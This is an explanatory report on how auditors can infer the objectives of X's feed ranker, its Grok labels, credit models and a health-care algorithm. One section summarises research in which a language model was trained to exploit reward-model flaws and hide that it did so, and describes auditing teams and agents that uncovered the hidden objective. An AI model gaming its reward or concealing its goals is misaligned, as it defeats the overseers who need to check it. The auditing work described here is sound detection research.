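In January 2026, X published a rewritten recommender in a new repository. Bekavac and Mayer didn't analyse it because they had already begun their study and X's help pages still referred to the old recommender. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, Musk promised an update every four weeks. The repository's notes list the next update on 15 May, nearly four months after the January release.

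The new system relies on a large neural network adapted from Grok-1, an earlier version of the Grok language model. In its notes to the code, X reports that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most of its rules of thumb. The network learns from the sequence of posts that each user has liked, replied to or shared. It scores each candidate post separately, so a post's score doesn't depend on the others in the batch. An auditor can therefore change one post and compare its scores before and after. The May update added a small trained version of the ranker (a download of about 3 gigabytes) and a program that runs the whole process from finding posts to ranking them.

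Neither the January nor the May release contained the production weights. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted the omission in January. After the May update, *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* traced the weights to a module that X hadn't included.

X published the weights on 13 August, according to a Russian news report, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"; Antipov, 2026). Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes TechCrunch's report that the release made the published code 10 to 15 times larger. The release closes the worst gap for anyone auditing the feed's objective, but it is still unclear whether the published weights are the ones X uses in the live feed.

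The main surprise is the low weight on replies. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports a weight of 5 for an ordinary reply, down from 13.5 in 2023, while a like stays at 0.5. X adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts when the viewer and the poster follow each other, for a total of 20. The system therefore gives a friend's post a large advantage if it predicts that the viewer will reply, and very little if it predicts that the viewer will read without replying. The comparison with 2023 is only approximate, because the weights now multiply a different model's predictions.

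The model now predicts roughly sixty actions, and several rules adjust the weighted total:

- An author's second post in the feed keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, the third 43.75 per cent, and later ones never less than 25 per cent.
- Replies and reposts lose a quarter of their score even when the viewer follows the account, and so does everything from accounts the viewer doesn't follow.
- A post by someone with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to around the fifteenth place if few people have seen it.
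- A final step spreads out posts that are too similar to each other.

A reader who stopped at the table of weights would miss X's decision to give small accounts a chance.

The weights have also kept changing. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, lists the values in a release from early December 2026. Set beside the August figures, they show why an auditor should compare ratios:

| Predicted action | August | December | August, in likes | December, in likes |
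|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 | 1 | 1 |
| Reply between people who follow each other | 20 | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| Copying a link | 20 | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 | −86 | −79 |

Mick reports that the penalty for "not interested" has grown, which is true both in points and relative to replies. But the weight on a like grew faster, so it takes fewer likes to offset a "not interested" than it did in August. The weights on copied links and replies between friends stayed the same, so these actions lost almost a third of their value relative to likes. Somebody who checked only the reply weight in December would have seen no change.

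*What's missing*, an anonymous set of notes, lists parts that X has still not published: the prompts for its content-labelling service, the original values of several cut-offs, which X replaced with 9.99, and the trained parameters of the live ranking model. Outsiders can run the ranker themselves, as Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch, but without the live parameters their predictions will differ from those that order people's feeds.

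### When a language model supplies the labels

The formula can be completely public while some of its inputs depend on judgements that outsiders can't examine. In the 2025 code, Grok can attach 13 pieces of information to each post, including whether it is spam or "low quality" and how much it resembles "slop". X's code receives only the results of these judgements, and Bekavac and Mayer found no definition of any of these terms in the release.

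X's older moderation models were easier to inspect. Their design was visible in the 2023 code, so a researcher with access to one could have studied how it separated acceptable posts from abusive ones. For a language model like Grok, the prompt is the nearest thing to a written rule, but it doesn't determine the answer. Grok labels each post once and X stores the result, but running the same model on the same post again might produce a different label. An auditor who wants to know why a post disappeared in March therefore needs the label X stored in March, not just the prompt and the model.

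A label's name is poor evidence of what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer report that Meta's AI agent, Muse, receives a message that certain web addresses are on a "safety blocklist". The list includes the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press. Similarly, "low quality" could mean badly written, repetitive or politically unwelcome. To find out which, an auditor would need a sample of labelled posts and people to judge them independently.

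These labels can change the feed's objective as well as remove posts. Mick reports that X now labels posts that seem to fish for replies and that, according to X's own description, predicted replies to those posts don't count in the ranking. Suppose a friend's post has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply. With the December weights, the like adds 0.07 and the reply adds 0.60, for a total of 0.67. If Grok decides that the post is fishing for replies, the weight on a reply drops from 20 to zero and the score falls to 0.07, a loss of almost 90 per cent. X hasn't published the criteria for that decision.

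This rule is a reasonable response to people gaming the reply weight, but it may also catch someone who sincerely asks friends for advice. Mick couldn't confirm that the rule is live, because the last switch isn't in the public code. Mick thinks it probably is, since the system already looks up the labels of the top 200 posts each time it builds a feed.

A wrong label can reduce a post's reach more among people who don't follow its author than among followers. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that X applies 26 more checks to a post when the viewer doesn't follow its author, including spam filters that X has tuned to catch as much as possible, even though this causes more mistakes. X seems to reason that wrongly hiding a stranger's post matters less than wrongly hiding one from an account the viewer follows. A wrong label might therefore cut an author off from most of their potential audience without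 any of their followers noticing.

Some labels don't affect ranking. The 2025 code has one for a post's political inclination, with values including left, right and neutral. A comment in the code describes it as a measurement that doesn't influence recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the code can record how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts each user sees if X turns that logging on. Services outside the release could use those records, so an auditor would have to ask X where they go.

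X uses a Grok-based network for the ranking itself, but people still choose the weights that combine its predictions. If a company asked a language model to put posts in order directly, there would be no such weights to read, and the objective would depend on the prompt and on whatever the model had learned in training. Mark Zuckerberg has told investors that Meta is working on merging language models with its recommendation systems, which Bekavac and Mayer cite as a sign of where the industry is heading. If companies do use language models to rank posts directly, auditors will have to look for objectives inside trained models.

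### Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic tested whether auditors can uncover a model's hidden objective. One group of researchers deliberately gave a language model a bad objective, getting high scores from reward models, which are programs that grade a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher marks to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws, and finally to avoid revealing what it was doing. The model also exploited flaws that had appeared only in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general goal as well as a set of habits.

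Four teams who didn't know the objective then had three days to find it. The three teams with the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed.

The successful teams searched the training data for anything suspicious, tried prompts that might expose the model's objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many components that people can try to interpret. In a follow-up study, researchers who already knew the objective used a much simpler method, which was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation. This worked because its text included information that it had been trained to withhold only in the assistant's role.

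Later work has tried to automate the search. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave the same problem to an AI agent, which found the objective in 13 per cent of its attempts. The rate rose to 42 per cent when the researchers combined the findings of many investigations.

*AuditBench* (2026) covers a wider range of cases, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator did best with black-box tools, especially ones that generated many different prompts, although tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped. The failure of Anthropic's fourth team therefore doesn't show that black-box audits of language models are hopeless. It was the only black-box team, and it may have been less lucky or less skilled than the others.

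An auditor who has the weights of a ranking system like X's can read the main part of the objective directly, so most of this effort would be unnecessary. The conversational tricks also wouldn't work on X's ranker, because it produces probabilities and can't answer questions.

The value of training data does carry over to feeds. Narayanan argues that two feed models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. An auditor would therefore learn a lot from the records used to train X's ranker, including whether an angry reply and a friendly one both count as a "reply". Those records contain people's private behaviour, so X would have to provide them under secure conditions.

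Anthropic's methods would probably be most useful for the model that supplies the labels. An auditor could check Grok's "low quality" label for political slant by giving Grok pairs of posts that differ only in which party they criticise, and could search its training data for the cause of any difference. This would be harder in one respect than Anthropic's game, in which the teams were looking for a single planted objective and the organisers could tell them whether they had found it. A slant in a labelling model could easily be an accident of training that has several causes and that nobody at the company knows about.

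## Inferring the objective from what the system does

Auditors with black-box access see only what a system did, such as the order in which it showed posts, and must infer an objective that would explain it. In simple cases they can do this with a little algebra. In practice, several objectives usually fit the same behaviour, and a small mistake in the auditor's measurements can produce a convincing but false result.

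### Working out a weight from rankings

Suppose a feed scores posts using only two predictions:

score = P(like) + w × P(reply)

The auditor wants to find w, which is how many likes a reply is worth. Take posts A (10 per cent chance of a like, 1 per cent chance of a reply) and B (4 per cent and 3 per cent) from the earlier example. The feed ranks A above B, so:

0.10 + 0.01w > 0.04 + 0.03w

This means that w is below 3. The feed also ranks post C (5 per cent and 4 per cent) above post D (10 per cent and 1 per cent), so:

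0.05 + 0.04w > 0.10 + 0.01w

So w is above 1.67 and, from the two comparisons, a reply is worth between 1.67 and 3 likes. That range is narrow enough to confirm that replies count for more than likes and to refute a claim that they count 27 times as much.

To narrow the range for w, the auditor should look for two posts that would tie if w were at the midpoint of the range. For example, a post with chances of 8 per cent and 1 per cent ties with a post with chances of 1 per cent and 4 per cent if w is 2.33. Whichever post ranks higher, the auditor can rule out half the range.

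*Uncovering Influence Cookbooks* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2016) proposed a similar method for services like Klout, which ranked social media users by influence. The auditor creates several identical profiles, performs a different action with each, and counts how many repetitions of one action affect rank as much as doing another once. The paper compares this to weighing fruit on a scale that only shows which side is heavier. You can find out how many oranges weigh as much as a melon, but not what a melon weighs in grams. The method also can't prove that a factor has no weight, because a factor that matters a thousand times less than the others might never change the order.

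Le Merrer and Trédan assume that the auditor knows exactly how each action changes the system's inputs. Someone auditing a feed rarely knows this, and the calculation above can go wrong in several ways:

- **The auditor can't see the predictions.** People outside the company can count a post's likes and replies, but they don't know what the model predicted for a particular viewer. If the model gave B a 1.5 per cent chance of a reply instead of 3 per cent, A's higher rank only shows that w is below 12.
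- **Filters and discounts intervene.** If the feed cut B's score by a quarter because the viewer doesn't follow its author, the limit rises from 3 to 5.6. If a filter removed B altogether, its absence is no evidence about w.
- **The weights change.** Suppose w was 1 in August and 5 in December. An auditor who saw A above B in August and C above D in December would conclude that w was between 1.67 and 3, although it never was.

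### When several objectives fit the same behaviour

Even an auditor who knew every prediction could be wrong about the form of the score. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* recommends that feeds scale down a post's score if its predicted replies and quotes fall below a threshold. Imagine a feed in which likes and replies count equally, but any post with less than a 2 per cent chance of a reply loses a quarter of its score. It would rank the posts from the example in the same order as a feed in which a reply is worth two likes:

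| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if a reply is worth 2 likes | Score with equal weights and the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| A and D | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.0825 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The difference matters if the auditor wants to recommend a change. In the paper's simulation of Twitter's 2023 algorithm, changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of posts from unreliable sources and sometimes increased it, while a threshold reduced it significantly.

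This is a problem of identifiability, or whether the evidence could single out one objective among all those that would produce the same behaviour. More observations of the same kind don't help, but a different kind can. Here the auditor needs two posts that both clear the threshold, such as E (9 per cent and 3 per cent) and F (6 per cent and 5 per cent). The feed with equal weights puts E first, and the feed that counts a reply as two likes puts F first.

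Economists have long faced the same problem with shoppers. Their theory of *revealed preference* infers what people want from what they buy at different prices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) explains the theory's central result, Afriat's theorem, which gives a test of whether any consistent objective could explain a set of choices.

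Suppose apples cost £1 and pears £2, and a shopper spends £5 on one apple and two pears. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends £5 on two apples and one pear. Each time, the other basket would have cost only £4. The shopper seems to prefer each basket to the other, so no stable objective that values more fruit over less can explain both choices. If the choices contain no such contradiction, at least one objective fits them, but so do many others, including any that rank the baskets in the same order.

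Krishnamurthy applies the test to an enemy radar. A drone varies its movements, and an observer uses the radar's responses to work out what the radar is optimising. Krishnamurthy also discusses how to design a radar that hides its objective from the test. A company could presumably design a feed that does the same.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* extends the idea to systems whose decisions affect the situations they face later. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much of a given reward as possible. The inverse version starts from the system's behaviour and tries to recover the reward. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for every reward that fits a given pattern of behaviour:

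r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here r is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and π is how often the system takes that action. T is the chance that the action leads to each new situation s′, and γ and λ are the weights the system gives to future rewards and to variety in its actions. The auditor can set v, the long-run value of each situation, to anything and still get a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that this choice of v is essentially the only ambiguity, provided that the auditor knows T and γ. It adds that no statistical method can remove the ambiguity using the same data.

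One feed might earn a point for every minute a user spends on it. Another might earn the same points, plus a bonus of 10 when someone becomes a regular user and a penalty of 10 when they stop being one. Everyone stops eventually, so the bonuses and penalties cancel out. Both feeds will show people the same posts if future points count as much as present ones. An auditor couldn't tell from behaviour alone whether the company had rewarded its feed for creating regular users.

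Rolland and colleagues show that observing a system optimise the same objective in two or more environments can remove the ambiguity, except for a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. Each environment supplies its own set of equations, and the auditor can calculate in advance whether the environments differ enough. For a feed, the environments might be two countries that use the same ranker. However, no number of environments is enough if the situation includes something that changes regardless of what the system does, such as the weather or the stock market. For a feed, the news is roughly such a factor. The problem is easier if the auditor can assume that the objective is a weighted sum of a few known quantities, so a company's list of predicted actions is useful even without the weights.

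The auditor also has to know what the system predicts will happen, because different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce the same actions. For example, a post with many replies may rank low because the feed gives replies little weight, or because the model predicted that this viewer was unlikely to reply. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much an observer can infer about an AI system's internal model of the world from its behaviour.

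Researchers have tried these methods on language models and found the same ambiguity. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward that would explain how training changed a model's answers, but acknowledges that other rewards could explain it too. The choice can matter because, as *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) points out, two rewards may produce identical answers during training and very different ones in new conditions. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) estimates a range of plausible objectives instead of picking one, and treats a wide range as a sign that the data are insufficient to identify the objective. Auditors of feeds should also report ranges, for example that a reply is worth "between 1.67 and 3 likes" instead of "about two".

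### Four designs open to outsiders

Outsiders have to create or find varied conditions. In *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) explain that anyone who wants to show cause and effect must specify what they change, which outcome they watch and how they measure it. An auditor who changes nothing can only report patterns, such as a high number of angry posts in a feed.

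| Design | What it can show about the objective | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Sock-puppet accounts | What the system promotes to an account whose whole history the auditor controls | The accounts don't behave like people |
| Donated user data | What the system promotes to real people | Volunteers differ from other users, and their histories are partly unknown |
| Matched pairs | Whether one feature affects the result | Opposite effects cancel out in the average |
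| Random assignment | What one feed does to people compared with another | The two feeds differ in several ways at once |

The largest sock-puppet audit of X used AI to make its accounts more realistic. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts for 24 days from the US election on 5 November 2024. They based the accounts on 14 invented people, each with an age, home city, education and political outlook drawn from survey data. OpenAI's GPT-4o read each post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Every account had eight sessions a day, half on the For You feed and half on the chronological Following feed.

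For You showed more posts that were toxic, polarising or political than Following did. It also showed more right-leaning posts to accounts on both sides of politics, and fewer left-leaning posts to right-leaning accounts. But For You also draws on posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the whole effect of changing feeds and can't separate the effect of the ranking from that of the different pool of posts.

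The accounts' behaviour was also partly artificial, because the researchers told GPT-4o to react to at least one in every five posts. They had a good reason, since an account that never reacts may give the system little to learn from. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that passively watched partisan videos didn't get feeds with a clear political slant. An auditor who hadn't checked whether passive watching was enough to train the accounts might have reported that TikTok doesn't personalise political content. For the main study, the researchers changed their training method and checked each account's recommendations before using the account.

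Platforms can also block test accounts. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), an audit of the 2022 US midterm elections, lost data from two of its 20 accounts because of restrictions Twitter imposed. With so few accounts, losing two could noticeably change the result.

Morosini and colleagues also used matched accounts. For each invented person, they ran 20 standard accounts, 20 with a different location, 20 with a different age and 20 with a different gender. GPT-4o's instructions stayed the same, so any oddities in its behaviour should cancel out when the auditor compares these groups, but not when the auditor generalises to real users. Averaged over all 14 invented people, changing these details had almost no effect. For individual people, there were about twice as many significant effects as chance would produce, in different directions.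 This suggests that X's feed responds to such details, but roughly half of the significant effects are probably due to chance, and the audit can't identify which ones.

### Engagement and what users say they want

Donated data can show whether real people want what the feed shows them, which sock puppets can't. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and hid them while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which timeline each came from.

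The table gives the difference between the two timelines in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological timeline varied.

| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their own political out-group | −0.17 |
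| Whether readers wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether readers wanted to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred Twitter's selection overall, but preferred the chronological selection of political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the platform. These results count against the idea that the feed gave people the political tweets they said they wanted, and fit an objective based on engagement. They don't show which kind of engagement mattered most, because heavy weights on likes, replies or time spent could all favour angry tweets.

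Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed that gave people what they asked for might therefore be calmer but more one-sided. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, so a real feed built this way could differ.

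The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's US users overall. The chronological timeline also wasn't a neutral baseline, because Twitter's ranking had influenced whom people followed.

### Random assignment on X

Random assignment can show how a feed affects people over time. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in summer 2023. They ran the study without X's involvement, and 4,965 people finished it.

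About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became 0.14 standard deviations more engaged with X, and their views on policy and current events became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For example, about 25 per cent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither their party loyalty nor their hostility to the other party changed significantly.

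Switching away from the algorithmic feed had no significant effect on political views. Gauthier and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. People who switched to the algorithmic feed were more likely to start following conservative activists, and would still have seen those activists' posts if they had switched back. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only turned the algorithm off, also found no effect on political attitudes. A feed may have had political influence even if turning off its algorithm changes nothing, because much of the influence may already have happened.

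The people who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. That group had only about 1,200 participants, so the estimates of the effects of switching to the algorithm are fairly imprecise. About 15 per cent of all participants said they hadn't used their assigned feed most of the time, which would tend to make the effects look smaller.

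Some participants also let a browser extension record the first 100 posts in both feeds, which gives better evidence about the objective:

| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Average comments per post | 145 | 722 |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
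| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |

The difference in engagement is far larger than the difference in political slant. This fits what X's code shows about the feed, although posts also get more likes when they are ranked higher, which may explain some of the difference in engagement.

The results may also depend on when the experiment took place. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modelled the effect of a chronological feed and found that this feed increased engagement in about a third of the months studied. An auditor who ran a short experiment in one of those months could conclude that X's ranking doesn't serve engagement. X may also have changed its algorithm during the seven weeks without the researchers knowing.

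Researchers can avoid the problem of feeds that differ in several ways by changing the ranking themselves. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which a browser extension moved hostile political posts up or down within X's own feed, which changed how people felt about the other party. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) randomly assigned consenting users to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankers, most of them designed to reduce polarisation. Such experiments don't show what the platform's objective is, but they show how a different one would affect users, which can help an auditor judge whether the company had a better option.

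### Effects and intentions

Gauthier and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that X's feed moved some users' opinions in a conservative direction in 2023, but not that anyone at X wanted this. The same feed could have come from a rule favouring conservative posts, or from one favouring posts that get many reactions at a time when conservative posts happened to get more of them.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, prefers the second explanation. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), he describes such shifts in opinion as a possible by-product of competition for attention. An earlier study, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, gives this some support. It found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it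 in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform. Gauthier and colleagues write that effects like theirs depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, but their experiment didn't test this.

An auditor could test the by-product explanation by repeating the study in a country where left-wing posts get the most reactions. If the feed promotes left-wing posts there, engagement is probably the cause. If it still promotes conservative ones, that explanation looks much weaker. With access to the model, the auditor could instead compare conservative and liberal posts with the same predicted engagement. If the conservative posts consistently rank higher, something else in the system must be favouring them.

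Even that wouldn't prove intent, because a badly trained spam filter could have the same effect. An auditor needs internal records to show what people at a company meant to do. Records can also show whether the company found out about an unintended effect and decided to keep it, as Facebook did for a time with the angry emoji. Once a company makes that decision, it is responsible for the effect, whatever it originally intended.

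### How name-matching errors created a finding

An auditor can choose a sensible design and still get the wrong answer because of a clerical error. In *Invisible to the Machine*, Pitenin (2026) studied which cafés, restaurants and bars AI assistants recommend in two areas of Bali. Pitenin listed 4,776 venues and spent a week asking ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 96 questions, each several times, collecting 2,208 answers. At least 85.6 per cent of the venues were never recommended.

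One aim was to find out whether being listed on Foursquare, a database of places, made AI assistants more likely to recommend a venue. At first it seemed to, because the odds of a recommendation were 1.70 times as high for listed venues as for unlisted ones. Pitenin then found that the software that matched names in the assistants' answers to names on the list was making mistakes. After the matching was fixed, the same answers gave an odds ratio of 0.84, which was not significantly different from 1, the value that means no difference.

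The mistakes had this effect because they were more common for venues that weren't on Foursquare. Suppose there are 100 listed and 100 unlisted venues, and the assistants recommend 20 of each, so the true odds ratio is 1. If the software fails to recognise seven of the recommended unlisted venues, the auditor counts only 13. The odds are then 20 to 80 for listed venues and 13 to 87 for unlisted ones, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.7. If the software had missed seven of each kind, the odds ratio would have stayed at 1.

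A second error came from the way Pitenin built the list. Venues with published opening hours seemed much less likely to be recommended, with an odds ratio of 0.54. But Pitenin had added 70 venues by looking up names that the assistants had mentioned, and that lookup didn't collect opening hours. Almost all of the added venues had therefore been recommended, and their hours were missing. The false result passed a strict test for statistical significance, which protects against chance but not against a mistake in the data.

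The audit also shows how a matched-pair test can miss part of a system. Pitenin cites an experiment in which language models chose between hotels with randomly varied features, and a top rating raised a hotel's chance of selection by 31.6 percentage points. In Bali, a venue's star rating had no detectable effect on whether the assistants recommended it, but among recommended venues, higher-rated ones were more likely to come first. The hotel experiment showed the model every hotel, so it couldn't test how a hotel comes to be considered. A test of how a feed ranks two posts has the same gap if the feed never gathers most posts for ranking.

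Pitenin's remaining findings are correlations. Norly, the company that funded and conducted the audit, sells tools for managing reviews and visibility in AI answers, so it stands to benefit from the finding that venues with more reviews get more recommendations. But it published its plan in advance and reported results that didn't help it, including the one about Foursquare.

Audits of feeds are open to the same kinds of error. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) used data from Twitter users' feeds. Its records of the chronological feed, which was made up only of posts and retweets from followed accounts, included about 4,800 accounts that participants didn't follow, alongside 7,400 that they did. The unfollowed accounts appeared because when a followed account retweeted something, the data named the original author. An auditor who missed this could have wrongly accused Twitter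 of adding strangers' posts to the feed.

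## Auditing the objective of a credit score

In a credit decision, a model predicts how likely an applicant is to repay, and a rule turns that prediction into an approval, a credit limit and an interest rate. A lender can change its objective by changing only the rule, so an auditor who examines the model alone may miss the change.

### From a prediction to a loan

Suppose a lender gains an amount r from each borrower who repays and loses an amount c on each one who doesn't, which is how Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, describe a profit-seeking lender. If p is the predicted chance of repayment, a loan makes money on average when:

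p × r > (1 − p) × c

Adding p × c to both sides gives p × (r + c) > c, so the lender should approve anyone for whom:

p > c / (r + c)

If a lender gains $200 from a good loan and loses $1,800 on a bad one, its cut-off for approval is a 90 per cent chance of repayment (1,800 / 2,000). If late fees then raise the average gain from a good loan to $600, the cut-off falls to 75 per cent (1,800 / 2,400). An applicant with an 80 per cent chance of repaying used to cost the lender $200 on average and now earns it $120, so the lender now wants customers it used to turn away, even though its risk model hasn't changed.

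Fees also vary between customers. A lender that predicts these fees can set a different cut-off for each applicant. If two applicants both have an 80 per cent chance of repaying, the lender might approve only the one it expects to pay $400 in late fees.

An auditor can also use the formula to work out what a cut-off implies about the lender's gains and losses. A cut-off of 0.90 makes sense if a bad loan costs nine times what a good one earns, and a cut-off of 0.75 if it costs three times as much. Suppose a lender approves people at 0.75, but its accounts show a gain of $200 and a loss of $1,800. It may be losing money on everyone between 0.75 and 0.90, or it may have income that the auditor hasn't found. The explanation may also be innocent, for example that the lender is accepting losses to gain market share or knows that its model exaggerates risk. The auditor should ask for the profit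 calculation behind the cut-off before drawing a conclusion.

### Four things to check

The auditor should begin with the definition of default. FICO's score predicts whether someone will fall more than 90 days behind, while Blattner and colleagues counted defaults of any severity. In a group of 100 similar borrowers, 80 might always pay on time, 15 might pay a month late once and then catch up, and 5 might stop paying. If every late payment counts as a default, their chance of repaying is 80 per cent, and a lender with a cut-off of 90 per cent refuses them all. If only the last five count, their chance is 95 per cent, and the lender approves them all. The loss figure has to match the definition, since a borrower who pays a month late doesn't cost the lender $1,800. The period matters too, because a 24-month definition counts someone who stops paying a five-year loan in the third year as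 a success.

The auditor next checks which applicants' outcomes are missing from the data. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), a law firm's audit of a US lending platform, explains that if an earlier model wrongly refused a group of safe applicants, no repayment records exist to correct the mistake, and it carries over to the next model. An auditor can ask whether the lender has ever approved a random sample of people below its cut-off. If it hasn't, credit bureau records may show how refused applicants handled loans from other lenders, although those loans may have had different terms.

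Third, the auditor should establish whether the target is risk, profit or response to marketing. CarCorp's abandoned model would have predicted only whether somebody's credit score was above 500, which is none of these. Upstart, the platform that Relman Colfax monitored, predicts both default and early repayment, and combines them into an estimate of the cash a loan will bring in. Early repayment is good for borrowers but can cost investors interest. Suppose a lender earns $600 from a borrower who takes the full term and $200 from one who repays early, and loses $1,800 if either defaults. To break even, it needs the first to have a 75 per cent chance of repaying and the second a 90 per cent chance. If both have an 80 per cent chance, a lender that maximises profit approves the borrower who would take the full term and refuses the one who would repay early.

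Lenders use marketing models to choose whom to approach before anyone applies. Relman Colfax's final report (2024) warned that lenders often base this choice partly on how likely people are to qualify. A lender's approval rates could then look equal across groups because it never invited the people it would have refused. The auditor therefore needs to know the targets of both the model used to select people for offers and the model used to assess applications.

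Finally, an auditor can check how the lender sets limits and prices. Upstart turns its predictions into approvals and interest rates using cut-offs and pricing strategies that vary between its partner banks and investors, so the same prediction can lead to different offers. The auditor can test a lender's rule by comparing the limits and rates given to applicants with the same predicted risk. If those who tend to carry a balance from month to month consistently get higher limits, the lender may be setting limits to earn interest. The difference could also have a good reason, such as verified income, so the auditor should ask which inputs the rule uses.

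### Re-ranking the same applicants

Once the auditor knows the target, the most useful test is to rank the same applicants by a different target and count how many change position. In this invented example, the lender can make only three loans, and a bad loan costs it $1,800.

| Applicant | Chance of repaying | Gain if repaid | Expected profit | Rank by repayment | Rank by profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
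| A | 0.97 | $200 | $140 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0.95 | $200 | $100 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 0.93 | $200 | $60 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 0.88 | $600 | $312 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 0.85 | $600 | $240 | 5 | 2 |
| F | 0.80 | $200 | −$200 | 6 | 6 |

Ranking by repayment gives the loans to A, B and C, while ranking by profit gives them to D, E and A. The auditor can compare the lender's actual approvals with both lists. If the lender says it considers only ability to repay but has approved D and E ahead of B and C, its rule doesn't match its stated purpose.

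With a real lender, the auditor would usually have to train a second model on a different target. It should use the same applicants, inputs and training method as the first, and approve the same number of people, so that any difference comes from the target. The auditor should also describe the applicants who are approved by only one of the models. If they make up 5 per cent of all applicants, the result is more worrying when nearly all of them come from the same few neighbourhoods than when they are a random mix.

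### The health-care study behind this method

The best-known example of this test concerns the US health-care algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for enrolment in a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

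The researchers could trace the gap to its cause because they knew the algorithm's target and had its inputs and scores, along with patients' later costs and health. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models the same way but on different targets, and compared the patients each one scored in the top 3 per cent.

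| Target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

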